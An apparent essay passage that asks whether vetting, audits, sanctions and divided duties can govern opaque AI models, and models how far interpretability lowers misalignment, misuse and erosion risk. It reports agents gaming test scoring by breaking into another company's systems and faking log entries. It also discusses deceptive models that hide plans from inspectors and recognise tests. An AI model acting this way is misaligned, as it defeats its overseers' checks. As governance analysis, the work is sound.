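Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people in 2018, to defend the double standard. A sensor gave a false reading, and an automatic system pushed the aircraft's nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high wouldn't have helped them. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people can examine and change a machine's design much more easily than a brain, so they are more responsible for what the machine does. They add that some networks use internal features that match no human concept, so nobody can truthfully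 explain how these networks work in terms of ordinary reasons.

The aircraft example applies only partly to neural networks, because engineers had designed that system and could look up how it worked. The point about responsibility still applies, since a developer who could find a fault by looking inside a model has less excuse for missing it. A language model can give ordinary reasons for almost any decision, but it is hard to find out whether they are true, as it was with the people who chose the stockings.

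Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* gives a better reason to treat AI differently. The hidden processes behind human decisions are much the same in everyone and change slowly, so people have long experience of what they lead to. The hidden processes in AI systems vary from one system to the next and change quickly. Hill argues that if a new kind of human had minds this varied and changeable, nobody should trust those humans with decisions either. On this view, the same standard applies to people and AI, and AI does worse by it. If so, the opacity of people matters less than whether the methods for governing them depend on what people have in common.

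### Vetting and track records

An employer who checks a candidate's qualifications, references and criminal record relies on familiar patterns in how people's traits fit together. Someone who has passed the accountancy exams can almost certainly understand a simple letter, and someone who has been honest for twenty years will probably be honest next month. A model's traits don't have to fit together this way. For example, when operating a computer, Claude Opus 4.6 gave harmful help that it rarely or never gave in conversation.

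An employer can test an AI model far more thoroughly than it can test a job candidate, for example by running the model through 10,000 interviews in a day and changing one detail each time. For vetting to work, the employer would have to test each new version on the actual job and keep the tests out of the model's training data. Even then, the model might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently at work.

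A track record avoids that problem because it comes from real work. Copies of a model can also build one quickly, because 10,000 copies working for an hour do as much as one person does in about five years. However, the record is useful only while the same model stays in the job. If the office wants six months of good work before it lets a model approve large payments, and the supplier replaces the model every four months, no version will ever qualify. The office could shorten the wait by running each new version on old cases, which it can't do with a new employee.

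A model's record of honest work with small sums is also weak evidence of what it will do with large ones. Employers have this problem with people too, but they have some idea of how people respond to temptation. With a model, it is safer to give each new version few permissions and add more as its record grows.

### Three signatures from one model

Offices also divide duties so that no one can both request and approve a payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists this among the methods that organizations can extend to AI agents, along with narrow permissions, records of actions and checks on suppliers. Dividing duties works if the people involved are unlikely to fail together.

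Suppose a payment needs three signatures, and each official is corrupt with probability 5%. If their corruption is independent, the chance that all three are corrupt is

$$0.05^3 = 0.000125 = 0.0125\%,$$

or 1 in 8,000. Now suppose three copies of one model sign instead, and the model has a 5% chance of a hidden goal that leads it to approve fraudulent payments. The copies have the same weights, so if one has the goal, they all do. They can fail together with probability 5%, which is 400 times as high.

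Extra copies of a model help against random mistakes, but not against mistakes that come from the weights, which all the copies share. If a model overlooks a forged invoice by chance in 5% of runs, three copies will all overlook it only 0.0125% of the time.

Using models from three companies may not solve the problem, because even a small chance of a shared fault outweighs the benefit of independence. If there is a probability $s$ that the three models share their faults completely, and they are otherwise independent, all three fail with probability

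$$0.05s + 0.05^3(1-s).$$

With $s$ at only 10%, this is about 0.51%, some 40 times the figure for independent officials.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models make similar mistakes. In one set of four-option questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure. It warns that people will rely more on AI to check AI while the models' mistakes become more alike.

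*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also gives weaker evidence of shared faults than it seems to. It reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasts had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But each error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would have a correlation of 1 without sharing any particular fault.

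Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each employer had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole increase.

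These studies measured mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes on exams don't necessarily share a tendency to approve fraud. But the studies do show that an office can't assume models are independent just because they come from different suppliers. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that many equally accurate models can disagree about individual people, so an office could choose models whose errors differ. Offices may not do this on their own, since the same paper describes a result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

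An office could also keep requiring one human signature. If the official is corrupt with probability 5%, independently of the model, the chance that every check fails drops from 5% to 0.25%. The official would have to judge the payment before seeing the model's answer, since people often accept wrong advice from a machine. The office would also have to control how the models communicate, or they might coordinate as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

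### Incentives and sanctions

Pay, fines and prison influence people because people care about money and freedom and expect to be around when the penalty comes. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who point out that robots don't necessarily care about money. A developer could train a model to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that such incentives exist to manage. Penalties also don't help when an agent fails because it can't do the job.

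Zerilli and colleagues argue that machines don't need sanctions, because nothing tempts them to behave badly. This argument was reasonable for the decision tools they had in mind in 2018, but it is less convincing for agents that broke into another company's systems to find out how their test was scored.

*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes explicit rules for AI agents, enforced by automatically detecting violations and imposing sanctions that outweigh the agent's gain. It acknowledges that human institutions also rely on conscience, emotion and concern for reputation, which it says are unlikely to work on AI agents. But nobody can reliably set a sanction that deters an agent without knowing how much the agent values what it would gain and lose. Governments can estimate this roughly for a rival state, but they may not know whether a model whose goals nobody can read would count being shut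 down as a loss. Developers can still retrain or withdraw a model that misbehaves, but only after the fault appears, and retraining may just teach the model to hide it.

Reputation is similarly hard to apply to AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends reputation and contracting systems for them, but expresses doubt that institutions will adapt quickly enough. An agent may also exist only for one task, which leaves nothing for a bad reputation to stay attached to. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore calls for an identifiable person or organization to be accountable for each agent. Sanctions such as liability can then influence the people in charge, whether or not the sanctions influence the model.

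### Audits and whistleblowers

A financial auditor compares a company's books with records the company didn't write, such as bank statements. An office can keep better records of an AI agent than of an employee, because software can log every action. The log has to be protected from tampering by the agent, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face faked entries in theirs.

An auditor can also have a model make the same decision again with no memory of the first time, which is impossible with an official. To check whether the model favors whichever of four bids comes last, the auditor can show it the bids in all 24 orders. This would reveal the kind of position effect that the people choosing stockings denied, and it doesn't require interpretability.

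Auditors will struggle more with the speed of AI systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a failure can spread through a system of agents before a person can step in, and that agents can come to exchange messages that people can't read. AI auditors could keep up, but they may share the faults they are looking for. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

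An audit of results can also leave the reason for good behavior unclear. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) found that different mechanisms can produce identical safety counts. If no agent leaks a confidential file, for example, the agents may be following the rule, or other software may be blocking their attempts. The difference becomes important if that software fails. The assessors working inside OpenAI could investigate this if their access allows it.

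Whistleblowing works when many people see the wrongdoing and at least one is willing to report it. Suppose 20 employees know about a fraud and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 88%. If the company replaces 18 of them with copies of a model that stays silent, the chance drops to 19%. Developers could train models to report wrongdoing, and a company could test this by planting a fake fraud thousands of times. But a model might report only the frauds it recognizes as tests, and one that reports too readily could overwhelm investigators with false accusations.

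### What depends on reading the model

The table separates what each method can do with tests, records and reruns from what would probably require interpretability.

| Method | Works without interpretability | Probably depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Finding faults that appear in realistic tests | Ruling out a hidden goal that no test triggers |
| Track record | Trusting one version with work like the work it has done | Trusting a new version, or higher stakes, without a long wait |
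| Division of duties | Combining models with people, or with models whose known errors differ | Showing that different models don't share a hidden goal |
| Incentives and sanctions | Influencing the people and companies responsible | Knowing what a model would treat as a loss |
| Outside audit | Checking actions and testing what changes a decision | Finding out why a model followed the rules |
| Whistleblowing | Relying on people who still see the work | Relying on models to report one another |

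Narrow permissions require the least knowledge of the model, since an agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, whatever the agent's goals. But competition will push offices to grant broader permissions.

The objection is therefore right about much of ordinary administration, where mistakes come to light and the office can correct them. Societies learned to govern people in the same way, by tightening the rules after each fraud or abuse. That approach is much less reassuring for an AI system whose first failure could do irreversible harm. Inspecting the model's internals would be most valuable for such a system, provided the inspection could detect the fault before anyone had seen its effects.

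## Estimating how far better interpretability lowers each risk

Finding a fault before it causes harm prevents nothing unless someone acts on the finding. Some harm would also happen without the fault, and what researchers learn about a model may help attackers. To estimate how much better interpretability would lower a risk, we need to answer four questions:

1. What share of the risk could a fully reliable inspection prevent if people acted on everything it found? Call this $s$.
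2. How much reliability does interpretability add? Let $r$ be the share of the problems inspectors now miss that they would then catch.
3. How likely are people to act on a finding in time? Call this $a$.
4. How much new risk does the knowledge create? Call this $b$, measured in percentage points.

The new risk is then

$$\text{new risk} = \text{old risk} \times (1 - s \times r \times a) + b.$$

All the inputs below are invented, because nobody has measured them. Suppose better interpretability lets inspectors catch half of the problems they now miss, so $r = 0.5$.

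| Route to catastrophe | Old risk | $s$ | $a$ | $b$ | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 | 7.9% |
| Misuse | 5% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 points | 4.9% |
| Erosion | 8% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 | 7.8% |

The estimate for misalignment is $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, so better inspection prevents 21% of the risk. Here $a$ is fairly high because a developer has its own reasons to fix a model that might turn against it. For misuse, $s$ is lower because users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and $b$ is above zero because research such as the refusal finding also helps people remove safeguards. For erosion, both $s$ and $a$ are low. Cost and speed drive much of the delegation, and the officials behind Robodebt knew what was wrong and continued anyway.

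An $r$ of 0.5 would be a big advance. The internal inspection in the earlier example misses 70% of hidden goals. If it fails independently of behavioral tests, $r$ is 0.3 and the misalignment risk falls only to 8.7%. If it finds only what those tests already find, $r$ is zero.

### When the gain is broad

In the example, interpretability removes about 2.4 percentage points of risk across the three routes, and 2.1 of those points come from misalignment. The next table changes some of the inputs.

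| Change to the example | Misalignment (was 10%) | Misuse (was 5%) | Erosion (was 8%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| Inspectors catch everything they now miss ($r = 1$) | 5.8% | 4.3% | 7.5% |
| Developers ignore most warnings about misalignment ($a = 0.2$) | 9.4% | 4.9% | 7.8% |
| Dangerous models stay closed (misuse $s = 0.6$, $b = 0.1$), and institutions must correct known faults (erosion $s = 0.4$, $a = 0.8$) | 7.9% | 3.9% | 6.7% |
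| A side effect adds 0.3 points to every route | 8.2% | 5.2% | 8.1% |

Better detection alone mainly lowers the risk of misalignment. Raising $r$ by 0.1 removes 0.42 points from misalignment, 0.12 from misuse and 0.05 from erosion. The gain extends to all three risks only in the fourth row, where providers can keep their filters in place and the law forces institutions to act on what they learn. Governments and companies would have to create those conditions, since interpretability research can't.

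The formula also probably overstates the benefit of interpretability. It uses the same $r$ for every route, although progress on one may not carry over to another, and it treats people as equally likely to act on every kind of finding. Suppose inspectors catch 90% of the missed problems in a company's flagship models and 10% in its other models, and that half of the risk comes from each group. The flagship models are expensive to hold back, so the company acts on 40% of the findings about them and on all of the findings about the others. The average share of problems caught is still 0.5 and the average share of findings acted on is still 0.7, but the misalignment risk falls by 1.4 points instead of 2.1.

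### How much more inspectors could catch

Optimists expect one advance to raise $r$ for several routes at once. Hyperdimensional imagines developers turning down the parts of a model that make it cheat, and using a near-perfect brain scan to monitor the deployed model for both deception and jailbreaks. This scenario covers only misalignment and misuse, and the newsletter's author has long-standing doubts about whether anyone can achieve it. After Cammarata's essay on neurons, one OpenAI employee predicted that alignment could become a normal science. thezvi, who collected such reactions, thinks the excitement was excessive.

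Cammarata gives a reason to expect better interpretability to lower several risks at once. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to pick out a vague concept such as deception from neurons that nobody has explained. If he is right, researchers could use one map of a model to look for hidden goals, dangerous knowledge and weak safeguards, instead of continuing to build one detector at a time. However, Neel Nanda told Wiblin that he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

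In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that explaining a model from its neurons and circuits up is the wrong goal. They compare a neural network to the weather, which nobody forecasts by tracking every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, and they doubt that anyone could distill its behavior into a paragraph of about a kilobyte. Any such summary would leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers are.

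An inspector who wants to know whether a model is lying doesn't need a summary of the whole model, so the argument about size is probably weaker than it looks. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a hidden goal may appear only in those cases.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the track record of interpretability research. Researchers once used saliency maps to show which parts of an image mattered to a network, until a 2020 paper found that the maps barely changed when some layers were filled with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons behind one task in a model with 70 billion weights, but those neurons performed less well when the researchers slightly changed the task's format.

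Their alternative is representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns across many neurons without first explaining each part. This counts as interpretability in the sense used here because it works on a model's activations, so they are disputing how to raise $r$. The probes that now help guard Claude and Gemini work in a similar way, which supports their view. But representation engineering also has trouble with unusual cases. Barez and colleagues report that steering a model by adding a direction to its activations often works less well on tasks only slightly different from those used to find the direction.

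*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Segerie, 2023) raises a problem for both approaches, quoting the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who points out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone inspects it. The model might cooperate because that is usually a good way to gain influence, and form a plan to seize power only when it sees a chance. An inspector who had read all its earlier activations perfectly would have found no plan. Inspectors would have to show the model a convincing opportunity and read its activations at that moment, but a model that recognizes tests might not be convinced.

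Segerie claims more broadly that people can probably do anything they want to do with interpretability better without it. AuditBench partly supports him, since the best behavioral tools found more planted behaviors than any internal tool. But he expected developers to rely heavily on reading models' written reasoning, which now reveals less than it did. Hubinger replied to the post that the other ways of detecting deception were even harder. Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he was more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and representation engineering. Sparse autoencoders have mostly disappointed in practical tests, so representation engineering is now the stronger of his two reasons.

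Undetectable backdoors are less of a worry when a model's goals arise by accident. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* argues that ordinary training is unlikely to produce behavior hidden that well.

An $r$ of 0.5 therefore seems plausible for problems that researchers can describe and collect examples of, such as known kinds of misuse. Nobody has shown a value close to that for hidden goals that arose by accident, even though most of the gain in the example comes from reducing misalignment.

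### How much of the risk inspection could prevent

Segerie also argues that AI would still be dangerous if researchers solved interpretability completely, just as atomic bombs are dangerous even though physicists understand how they work. He judges that at least half of the AI risks on a list from the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, don't directly involve deception or interpretability.

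The number of entries on a list doesn't show how much of the total risk they account for, but the example above is roughly consistent with Segerie's point. If inspections were perfect and people acted on every finding, they would prevent 6 points of misalignment risk, 1.5 of misuse and 1.6 of erosion, or about 40% of the 23 points across the three routes. A person can therefore accept Segerie's point and still think interpretability is worth a lot.

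Some of the remaining risk comes from people who want harmful outcomes. Barez and colleagues note that people can understand how a model refuses requests without knowing what it should value. A developer might correctly identify a model's goals and approve of them, even though pursuing those goals would harm everyone else. Better interpretability would only help that developer confirm that training had produced the intended goals.

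For misuse, knowing what a model contains may not be enough to tell whether it is dangerous. Segerie gives the example of a feature that responds to pictures of guns, which might appear both in a model that helps attackers and in one that spots weapons at an airport. His example suggests that a list of everything a model knows would lower the risk of misuse less than one might hope. He concludes that searching a network for dangerous features is pointless, because the danger comes from how its parts work together and how people use it. This goes too far, since a developer could still learn something from finding that a model has detailed knowledge of a nerve agent.

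The value of $s$ could also fall over time. Barez and colleagues point out that better training might prevent some failures that researchers now need internal inspection to find. They say safety researchers disagree about whether this will happen, and they expect to need such inspection in the near term.

### Whether people would act on a finding

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason for pessimism about $a$. In the experiment, pairs of people raced each other, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and paid better but carried a risk for the player who chose it. Players often chose it even at the highest risk level, 0.9, and those who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead.

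The players were playing a game and knew only a general level of risk, whereas an inspection might show a company a specific fault in its own model, which is harder to dismiss. Companies sometimes act on much weaker evidence, as OpenAI did when it paused some internal work on Astra because it could not rule out a critical cyber capability. The experiment suggests that a company that is behind may be less willing to do the same. If so, $a$ differs greatly between companies, which a single value does not show, and the company whose model most needs fixing may also be the most likely to ignore a warning.

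Rules can raise $a$. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed experts, who rated third-party audits among the most effective ways to reduce large-scale risks from AI. One expert added that audits are powerful only if someone has defined the acceptable risk and models that fail are kept off the market. Likewise, a probe's warning is more likely to be acted on if a law or contract already specifies what must happen next.

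### What the knowledge could make worse

Since $b$ is simply added, a small side effect can cancel a small gain. In the example, interpretability no longer lowers the risk if $b$ reaches 2.1 points for misalignment, 0.6 for misuse or 0.24 for erosion. Four side effects could plausibly be that large, and the evidence for them varies.

**False assurance.** Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no mechanism for deception and declares the model safe. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the model had such a mechanism, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the network, and that the team would certainly have recognized it. The clean result should then lower the chance to

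$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.90} \approx 7.2\%.$$

A company that treats 7.2% as zero may drop other precautions and end up less safe than if it had never looked inside the model. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report how much of a model they examined, which would help, though nobody can yet measure that share well. There is good evidence that internal tools can mislead people. Saliency maps have done so, and some tools in AuditBench made its investigator less successful. But there seems to be no documented case of a company releasing a dangerous model because an inspection of its internals had cleared it. Segerie suspects that some safety research mainly makes the development of powerful AI look legitimate, but he offers no data.

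**Faster capability research.** A better understanding of networks can help people build more powerful ones, which could raise all three risks. Sharkey and colleagues list more efficient architectures and better training procedures among the possible benefits of interpretability. Segerie says that research on induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, has already led to better architectures. He also points to a paper whose method for making models answer faster is much like one from interpretability, but the paper doesn't cite the interpretability work, so the method's inventors may have found it independently.

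These examples show that the effect is possible, but nobody has estimated its size. Thousands of researchers are already trying to make models more capable by other means, so interpretability may speed up that progress only slightly. A slight effect could still matter, because 0.3 points on every route would leave both misuse and erosion worse than before (last row of the table above).

**Wider deployment.** People may use models more once they seem safe. If risk grows in proportion to use, a 27% increase in use would cancel the 21% fall in misalignment risk, because $1/0.79 \approx 1.27$, and an increase of about 3% would cancel the 3% fall in erosion risk. Some growth seems likely, since interpretability could allow uses that opacity now blocks, but nobody has measured how much. Only the growth that interpretability causes belongs in $b$, which excludes the growth that competition and falling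 prices will cause anyway.

Better interpretability could give more control to whoever holds the tools, because anyone who can find and suppress a harmful tendency in a model may also be able to strengthen one. Barez and colleagues warn that the methods for correcting a false belief in a model can also plant one, and that more precise methods make such an attack harder to notice. Early editing methods damaged the model's other abilities, which might have exposed an attack, but newer methods have largely reduced that damage. A company or government could use them to bias a model that courts, schools and newsrooms rely on.

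The methods exist, but there is no good evidence that anyone has used them to gain power over an institution. Model owners could also do much of this without interpretability, since ordinary training can plant a hidden loyalty using a few thousand examples. Interpretability would add more to $b$ if it made such changes much easier to make or harder to detect. It might also help outsiders detect these changes, if they have access to the weights.

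Money and talent spent on interpretability are also unavailable for other safety work. Barez and colleagues report that training one kind of tool for a model with 9 billion weights can take thousands of hours of processor time, and the most advanced models are far larger. They recommend that funders compare the likely safety gain with what the same resources would achieve elsewhere.

### Other measures that could lower several risks

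Like opacity, competition between developers contributes to several risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes it as an amplifier that works independently of any particular capability or failure. A company in a race has less time to look for hidden goals, test its filters or help customers keep their staff in practice. Segerie thinks governments and companies could become safe by coordinating well enough, but no amount of interpretability would be enough by itself.

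| Measure | Misalignment | Misuse | Erosion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better interpretability | Could help most | Helps mainly with closed models | Helps people who want to contest decisions | Depends on people acting on findings |
| Slower deployment | More time to find faults before models gain power | More time to build defenses | More time to train staff and keep records | Rivals may not slow down |
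| Security of weights | Makes it harder for a model to copy itself elsewhere | Stops thieves from removing safeguards | Little effect | Does nothing about open-weight models |
| Outside access | More people look for faults, and companies find it harder to ignore them | Outsiders can test the safeguards | Courts and auditors can check decisions | More people could leak or steal the model |

Slower deployment looks like the broadest of these measures. If it lowered each of the three risks in the example by only a tenth, it would remove 2.3 points in total, nearly as much as interpretability does, and 1.3 of those points would come from misuse and erosion. The tenth is invented, like the other numbers. But if only careful companies slow down, careless ones may end up with the most powerful models. People would also have to wait for the benefits, and Barez and colleagues point out that developers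 would learn less from real use.

Security and outside access partly conflict, because every outsider with access to a model is another person who could leak it. Companies can reduce the conflict by having outsiders work on company machines, but this lets the companies decide what the outsiders see.

Outside access and interpretability strengthen each other, because access can raise $a$ and the formula multiplies $a$ by $r$. If outsiders made institutions twice as likely to act on a finding, $a$ for erosion would rise from 0.3 to 0.6 and the gain from 0.24 to 0.48 points. For misalignment, raising $a$ from 0.7 to 0.9 would increase the gain from 2.1 to 2.7 points. If $r$ were zero, raising $a$ would have no effect, because institutions can't act on faults that nobody has found. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* reports that experts likewise concluded that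 no single measure is enough.

### Why opacity could matter everywhere while interpretability helps in one place

People who call opacity a common cause of these risks often go straight on to say that interpretability would reduce them all. The formula separates these claims. Opacity contributes to a risk if seeing more of what a model does would prevent some of the harm while everything else stayed the same, which requires $s$ and $a$ to be above zero. Interpretability reduces the risk only if

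$$\text{old risk} \times s \times r \times a > b.$$

This condition is harder to satisfy, because other things will change too. Attackers learn from the same research, and institutions may delegate more to AI. In the example, opacity contributes to all three risks, but interpretability lowers misuse by only 0.1 points, and with a slightly larger $b$ it would increase misuse.

Interpretability may also improve in areas that matter little to a given risk. Researchers might learn to explain nearly all of a model's everyday answers but understand its behavior in rare situations no better than before. That would help an official explain why an application was refused, but it would do little about a hidden goal that a rare situation triggers.

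Timing also matters, because opacity can do damage that outlasts it. An office that let its skilled staff go while its model was opaque won't get them back when researchers learn to interpret the model. Interpretability that arrives ten years from now might therefore do much less to limit the loss of human understanding than the same advance would today.
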